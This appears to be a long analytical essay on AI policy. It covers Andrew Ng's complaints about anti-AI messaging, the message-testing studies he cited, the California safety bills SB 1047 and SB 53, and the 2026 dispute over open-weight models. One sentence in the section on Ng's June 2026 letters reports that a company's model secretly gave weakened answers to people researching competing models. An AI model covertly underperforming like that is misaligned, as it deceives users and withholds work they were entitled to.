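That spring, Ng himself complained about messaging in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He wrote that a large British study had tested messages designed to raise alarm about AI, and that the one about human extinction had largely failed. "Doomsayers" had pushed it a couple of years earlier, he wrote, and "our community beat it back". Messages about warfare and the environment worked better, so he expected a flood of arguments on those subjects. He added that messages about job loss and harm to children also moved people to act.

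Ng called AI-enabled warfare alarming and job losses tragic, and wrote that as a father he cared deeply about children's welfare. But he objected to one-sided treatment of these issues by organizations that stood to gain. He gave two examples of public fear going beyond the facts. He said data centers are very efficient for the work they do, and blocking them would hurt the environment. He also said some businesses that overhired during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs it did not cause.

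Ng's main historical argument in the letter is that oil companies spent years creating fear of nuclear power, and that the resulting rules held it back, leading to millions of premature deaths from air pollution. He is right that overcaution can kill people too. The comparison fits his own example of a company that sells a closed AI model and warns about open ones, because the oil companies also had a competing product to sell. It does not fit the nonprofits, which have no such product. His example of layoffs has a similar problem, since the exaggeration there comes from employers.

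Ng ended by suggesting that readers weigh an argument on its merits and also consider whether the people making it are consistent or are "just promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public".

### The British study

The study Ng described is almost certainly *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* by Social Change Lab, a British organization that researches protest movements. The title, date and findings all match his description. AI Panic covered the study that spring under a headline about the failure of doomsday warnings, according to Reletter's *AI PANIC*.

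Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act, according to the forum post. It had registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. On an index where the most mobilizing harm scored 100, the results included:

- environmental harm: 100;
- job loss: 58;
- harm to relationships: 38;
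- human extinction: 14.

These figures are positions on an index, not percentages of people. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so the study measured what people did as well as what they said they might do. However, signing a petition during a survey takes much less commitment than joining a campaign.

Ng reported the top and bottom of this list correctly, but his remark about jobs and children fits a different experiment better. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst. Social Change Lab's trial gave jobs a middling score and did not test the effect of AI companions on children, although participants expressed anger about child safety in their own comments.

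Neither experiment supports the idea that Ng's community defeated the extinction message. Trippenbach and colleagues instead blame psychology, saying people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no link between extinction and their own lives. The message regained attention in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the odds that researchers give for an AI catastrophe set off an online panic and became "a gut-level question" for millions of people. Hearing the claim through a public resignation is very different from reading it in a survey paragraph.

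### Was the study looking for ways to turn people against AI?

Ng complained of organizations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". Ng was right that Social Change Lab's research was meant for campaigns, and the group said so publicly. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, its director, Nadel (2025), asked for about $52,750 to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could "use immediately". He planned to advise at least two large advocacy organizations and brief at least five major funders.

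Ng was less accurate about the campaigns' aims. Nadel wanted people to take part in decisions about how to govern AI, and the petition in the trial called for regulation. People can support regulation without being anti-AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could sign the petition, and Ng himself wants large AI applications to carry heavy legal duties.

The study is also weak evidence of effective altruist funding. Nadel listed the lab's funders over the previous 12 months, who had given about $240,000 for work on AI, climate and animal rights. They included the craigslist Charitable Fund, the Climate Emergency Fund and two Joseph Rowntree trusts, but not Open Philanthropy or any of the four donors in Weiss-Blatt's account. The appeal for the AI study had raised nothing with 15 days left, so its funding may have come from elsewhere.

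### Message testing and ordinary campaigning

Weiss-Blatt complained about message testing well before Ng did. She accused two small groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, of testing which phrases worked on which voters. "Dangerous AI" did better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats, according to a summary by the newsletter Ben's Bites.

Most campaigns test their messages. Grow Progress, a company that sells message tests, found that 62 percent of the campaigns in its data had run at least one before their first big media purchase. The climate protest group Extinction Rebellion tested its appeals on more than 350,000 Facebook users and found that urgent instructions worked better than polite requests, the London School of Economics reported. Academics also test messages. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited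 climate messages* (Voelkel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten on 13,544 people. The other side of the AI debate does similar work. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the communications consultancy Teneo, advised the technology sector on winning over British "swing voters", whose views Teneo considered highly sensitive to how people talk about AI.

If Ng objected to message testing itself, his criticism would apply to nearly everyone in politics. It is stronger as a criticism of how a campaign uses the results. A group that believes AI threatens jobs can test three ways of saying so to find clear wording. But if a group believes AI may kill everyone, finds that this persuades nobody, and starts talking about water bills, it has changed the subject. Its listeners may end up supporting a policy for reasons the group considers secondary. These tests also measure only whether a claim persuades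 people, so a false claim about data centers can score as well as a true one.

There is evidence of both practices. The research firm Engagious (2026) tested scripts in favor of AI safety in July and August 2026. After the first round, it replaced one argument with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better. The forum post recommends that safety advocates open with nearby harms and let the public learn about larger ones later. Its author writes of the people fighting data centers, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." This is close to what Ng suspects, but the author is one newcomer who thinks the field has neglected this strategy, which suggests that the safety groups had not already switched to it. The author also rejects stirring up outrage and wants experts to write the rules.

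Much of the flood that Ng predicted arose without the help of message testing. Fortune (2026) reported that three separate trackers found American opinion on data centers moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Social Change Lab's results came out in March, too late to have caused that shift. In one Pennsylvania town, more than 1,800 people signed a petition that stopped a data center, while PauseAI's biggest protest against extinction risk, in London that February, drew about 300. Military AI was in the news because the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing to allow some uses of its models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, polled 2,200 adults about surveillance and autonomous weapons in early March, after that dispute had begun. In Britain, Wired-Gov reported that the think tank IPPR had described a growing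 "anti-AI coalition" that combined copyright disputes, worries about children, a boycott of ChatGPT and protests over extreme risks. People with such different complaints can reach similar conclusions independently.

### The dispute over state laws

Ng used the letter to support federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. The White House had proposed a legislative framework for AI that week. Ng argued that what he calls anti-AI propaganda had failed in Washington and moved to the states. He also argued that one state's bad law could stifle AI development across the country and perhaps the world. This is plausible for rules about building models, because a developer that trains one model for the whole country has to meet the strictest state's rules.

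Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that Congress had already rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation when Trump tried to achieve much the same by executive order in December 2025. Safety advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, had campaigned against the ban, objecting mainly that it would remove state protections without replacing them with national ones. The March 2026 framework was still a proposal when Ng endorsed it, and overriding state laws as he wanted would require an act of Congress.

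Ng says the framework would leave states in control of zoning, general consumer protection and their own use of AI, but would override state laws that limit AI development. This division matters for his worry about propaganda because the environmental message, which worked best in the British study, is most obviously useful in local fights over where to put data centers, and the framework would leave those to the states. Most of the laws it would override are the kind that safety groups want because of catastrophic risk, the subject that moved the public least.

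If one state can in effect set the rules for every developer in the country, a good safety law in California also protects people in Texas, which can count in favor of state action. Ng's argument for preemption therefore depends on his view that such laws usually do more harm than good, and on Congress being more likely than the states to get them right.

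## Whether safety lobbying threatened open-source AI

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. Ng called it an attack on open source. The bill is the best test of his complaint about lobbying, because safety advocacy groups helped write it and both houses of the California legislature passed it. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, Wiener's office named three sponsors, or outside groups that promoted the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the center's lobbying arm), Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. The third group's director, Teri Olle, spoke about the unchecked power of big technology companies rather than about extinction.

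### What the bill required

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill's text after Wiener's last major changes. The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of such a model that were fine-tuned (trained further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis from June, describes models this advanced as "not yet known to exist". If so, the bill would not have covered any model that open-source developers were using at the time.

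The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that committed what would be serious crimes with little human supervision. Developers would have had to:

- secure the model before training it, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol;
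- test before release whether it could cause or "materially enable" critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent this;
- hire an outside auditor every year and send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. The penalty could rise to 30 percent for later violations, and the attorney general could also seek damages.

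Nobody can shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a general duty to shut models down would have ended open releases. The bill limited this duty to copies that the developer controlled. The committee told open-source developers that they could "rest easy" about kill switches in the models they downloaded.

### Ng's objections and the August amendments

Ng had attacked the bill's liability rules in *Blenders Versus Bombs*. He went through its other mechanisms in a second letter, *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024). Wiener then amended the bill in August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained the changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They answered some of Ng's objections better than others:

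| Ng's objection | Before August | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are liable for what others do with a model | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care", and only for harm the model caused or materially enabled |
| Developers must certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Annual certification | Signed statement, with no penalty of perjury |
| A small board is open to capture | Five members, overseeing a new division that could charge fees | Nine members, overseeing an existing agency, and no new division |
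| Unfunded teams can't afford to comply | No minimum cost for fine-tuning | No duties for anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning |

Ng was right about the costs in the earlier version of the bill, and the committee was misleading when it said the bill affected only models that cost over $100 million. In the version the committee was describing, whether a fine-tuned model was covered depended only on the number of computing operations, and the new division could change that threshold from 2027. A small team could therefore have been covered. The amendment fixed this by adding a threshold of $10 million in spending on computation, which a team that can't pay for a lawyer will not reach.

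The amendments also removed the threat of perjury, which was probably never as serious as Ng suggested. He wrote that developers would have to declare under oath what harms a model might cause, although leading researchers did not know. But perjury requires intent to lie, as he acknowledged in a parenthesis, so an honest wrong guess would not have qualified.

Wiener only partly answered the objection to the board. One seat was for a member of the open-source community, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But the board was still unelected, and would have approved the rules for audits and the annual changes to the computing thresholds. It could not have changed the $100 million and $10 million minimums, so if large companies had captured it, they could have burdened other rich developers but could not have extended the law to small ones.

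Ng also complained that the text was vague and hard to follow, and the amended bill supports his complaint. Read literally, its definition of a "derivative" included copies fine-tuned for more than $10 million but left out those fine-tuned cheaply, although cheap fine-tuning is the usual way to remove safeguards. Other clauses still required developers to test whether safeguards could be removed this way. Calvin correctly pointed out that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law, but courts have rarely had to decide what it means for an AI model, so Ng's fear of an unpredictable jury remained fair.

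Ng quoted one part of the bill unfairly. He cited a duty to prevent misuse and unsafe modification of a model "and all covered model derivatives", followed by an ellipsis. He left out the words "controlled by the developer", which limited which derivatives the duty covered in both the June and August versions. A reader of the letter would think that developers had to protect copies on strangers' computers.

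### Large developers that release open models

The first objection was the hardest to answer. Most people who work with open models do not train them from scratch. They depend on companies such as Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, to pay for the training and give away the result. SB 1047 would have placed no duties on these users, but it could have made those companies more cautious about releasing models.

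The bill would have required developers to consider, before releasing a covered model, what people might do to it afterwards, including removing its safeguards. Ng had written that there was no known defense against this in open models. So a company would probably have had to keep a model's weights private if the model could help make a biological weapon without its safeguards. Releasing a less dangerous model openly would have been legal, but the company's lawyers might still have advised against it. The bill never took effect, so nobody knows how many releases it would have prevented.

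Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, thought this was right. In *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, a direct reply to Ng's first letter, he asked who would pay for half a billion dollars of damage if the developer did not. He compared AI to explosives, whose makers must follow rules on manufacture and sale, and asked why open-source developers should be exempt if they could not show that their models were safe. He added that anyone able to spend $100 million on training could afford some tests and paperwork.

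Marcus was right about the paperwork. He was less fair in saying that Ng wanted "an absolute free pass" for AI, since Ng had asked for strict rules on applications. The comparison with explosives also shows why Ng was worried. Unlike a seller of explosives, who can check each buyer, a developer that publishes a model's weights can't check who gets them. Applying the same rule to both would prevent the open release of any model in the dangerous category. That may be the right policy for a model that helps people make biological weapons, but its supporters should accept that it restricts open source.

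The amendments satisfied some critics. According to Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, Samuel Hammond, a think tank fellow who had opposed the bill, called the amended version "very reasonable". Vitalik Buterin, one of the donors in Weiss-Blatt's account, said the changes went further toward meeting his two main concerns. According to Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Wiener said he had made earlier changes for "the unique needs of the open source community". The sponsors would hardly have accepted a permanent exemption for most of the people who work on open source if they had been trying to suppress it.

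### Who lobbied on each side

Most of the largest AI companies fought SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions", according to LAist. OpenAI said that regulation should be federal and that the bill threatened AI's growth. Microsoft and Meta also sent lengthy letters, The Markup (2024) reported. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, still opposed the bill after it was amended. Its *FLOOR ALERT* (2024) told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

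Obsolete suggested that established companies opposed the law because, although a licensing system might suit them, no company wants more liability. This explanation is persuasive for OpenAI and Google, which kept their best models closed and would have gained the most if the law had hampered open ones. Meta's opposition is weaker evidence about regulatory capture, because Meta released open models and had the same reason to worry as Ng.

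Anthropic came closest to the behavior Ng suspected, since it offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it and got much of what it asked for. It mainly asked that the state penalize developers only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent, instead of for any failure to follow the rules. It also tried to make audits optional, but failed. The change Anthropic won made the bill easier for every covered developer, including its competitors, which does not fit the suspicion that it was trying to burden them.

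The bill's other supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Some of the bill's advocates questioned their opponents' motives, much as Ng did. In Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024), Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute said of AI companies that "they just don't want to face that accountability". That may be true of Google, but it doesn't answer the objections of developers who give their models away.

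TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* listed Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, among the bill's critics. His company depends on open releases, so he had an interest in the outcome, though a different one from that of a closed developer. The bill's opponents included both companies that sell closed models and people who feared losing open ones.

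### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill judged models by size rather than use, so it would cover large models doing harmless work but miss small ones in risky settings. His objection is close to Ng's distinction between technology and applications, but it is not about open source. A law that addressed it by dropping the $100 million minimum could cover the small developers that SB 1047 had exempted.

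Ng wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024). He said that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realized, and that the term "AI safety" now stood for speculative risks with little basis in science. In his view, this gave lobbyists an opening to enrich a few people at everyone else's expense.

Ng thanked researchers such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and several investors, including Marc Andreessen, Roelof Botha and Garry Tan of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Investors in AI companies can gain from the defeat of a safety law, so his suspicion about enrichment applies to some of his allies as well. He did not mention that OpenAI, Google and Meta had also been on his side. Their position was awkward for him because he had begun by accusing large companies of lobbying for such laws.

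### SB 53

Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It is mainly a transparency law. Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

SB 53 makes no general exception for open models, but it burdens them only lightly. Wiener left out the parts of SB 1047 that most troubled open-source developers: the required shutdown capability, the annual audits and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a company can publish the weights of a powerful model as long as it is honest about the model and its dangers. If Ng's allies had not defeated SB 1047, California might well have had the stricter law, so Ng can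 take some credit for the lighter one.

### Ng's letters of June 2026

By June 2026, the argument in Washington was about AI models' existing ability to find software flaws. Ng had accepted that attackers' use of this ability was a real danger, and in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* he thanked David Sacks and other officials for keeping the White House order reasonable. He still worried about lobbyists, but now because people who had previously argued for regulation with what he considered science fiction could cite a legitimate risk, which he called "an even more powerful weapon".

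This complaint differs from the one he made in 2023. Ng could dismiss rules meant to prevent human extinction by denying the danger, but with cyberattacks he has to show that a particular rule does more harm than it prevents. His example was hair braiding, for which many US states require hundreds of hours of training because of a tiny risk of infection. The example shows that governments can overreact to a real risk, but a cyberattack can do much more damage than unsafe braiding, such as disabling a bank.

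Later that month, Ng criticized Anthropic and the government in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had released its model Claude Fable 5 with limits on hacking and biological weapons, which he considered "well justified". But Anthropic had also restricted the model's use for research on competing language models, and at first had secretly weakened its answers to people doing that research. Ng said the company had used safety arguments "to hinder potential competitors". This is the best-documented example he has given of his original charge, because it concerns a specific restriction by a company that sells the product.

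The US government then required a license for any foreign national to use Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone. Ng argued that companies that market their products through fear make such controls more likely. Access was back by early July, but this restriction on a closed model, one of the harshest of the year, had given open source a boost. Fortune (2026) reported that it had made customers doubt whether they could rely on American models, and that many more US businesses were talking about open ones.

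### The open-weights dispute of 2026

The most capable open models were Chinese, which gave Washington another reason to consider restricting them. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese developers it accused of distillation, or training on an American model's answers to copy its abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had been urging closer scrutiny of open models, which Sacks said could amount to regulatory capture.

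On July 24 a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". By August 3 more than 270 companies and organizations had signed it, including Amazon, on whose board Ng sits, but not DeepLearning.AI or AI Fund. Some signatories had commercial reasons to sign, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out access to them. But Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that publishes open models, also signed, so commercial interest does not explain all the support.

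OpenAI and Google signed too. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But The Decoder cited a New York Times report that OpenAI, despite having signed, and Anthropic were both privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, whose low prices were hurting them. If the report is right, it supports what Ng wrote in 2023 about companies that would rather not compete with open source, but not his charge against nonprofits.

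Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wrote that banning US businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals or foreign armies. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones.

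The third proposal could effectively ban open weights for the most capable models, though it would not ban them as a category. If a closed model fails a test for help with biological weapons, its developer can add safeguards and monitor its users. The developer of an open model that fails has fewer remedies, because users can remove the safeguards. Unless researchers find safeguards that users can't remove, the developer would have to keep the weights private. Amodei mentioned research on training methods that might solve this problem, and said that tests should determine whether open models are riskier. SB 1047 had raised the same difficulty two years earlier.

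Ng and Amodei also disagree about whether attackers or defenders benefit more when everyone has a powerful model. Ng expects defenders to win in software eventually, because they can find the same flaws as attackers and patch them. Amodei's main counterexample was biology, where he feared that someone could quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defense would take years. Both could be right, in which case the argument for testing open models is much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

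Such tests threaten small developers less than the first version of SB 1047 did. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down leading companies while helping smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or training costs. As with SB 1047, these exemptions protect a volunteer team but not a rich company that gives away its best model.

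The dispute was still going on at the end of the year. In November, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) noted that the big American developers were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their advantage. On the day Nvidia's Jensen Huang was due before a Senate committee, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Huang and Amodei had disagreed about open source and China all year. Mandatory testing under American law could apply to Google's open Gemma models, if they were capable enough to be covered, but a Chinese company could still publish its weights for anyone to download. Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that this would require China's agreement.
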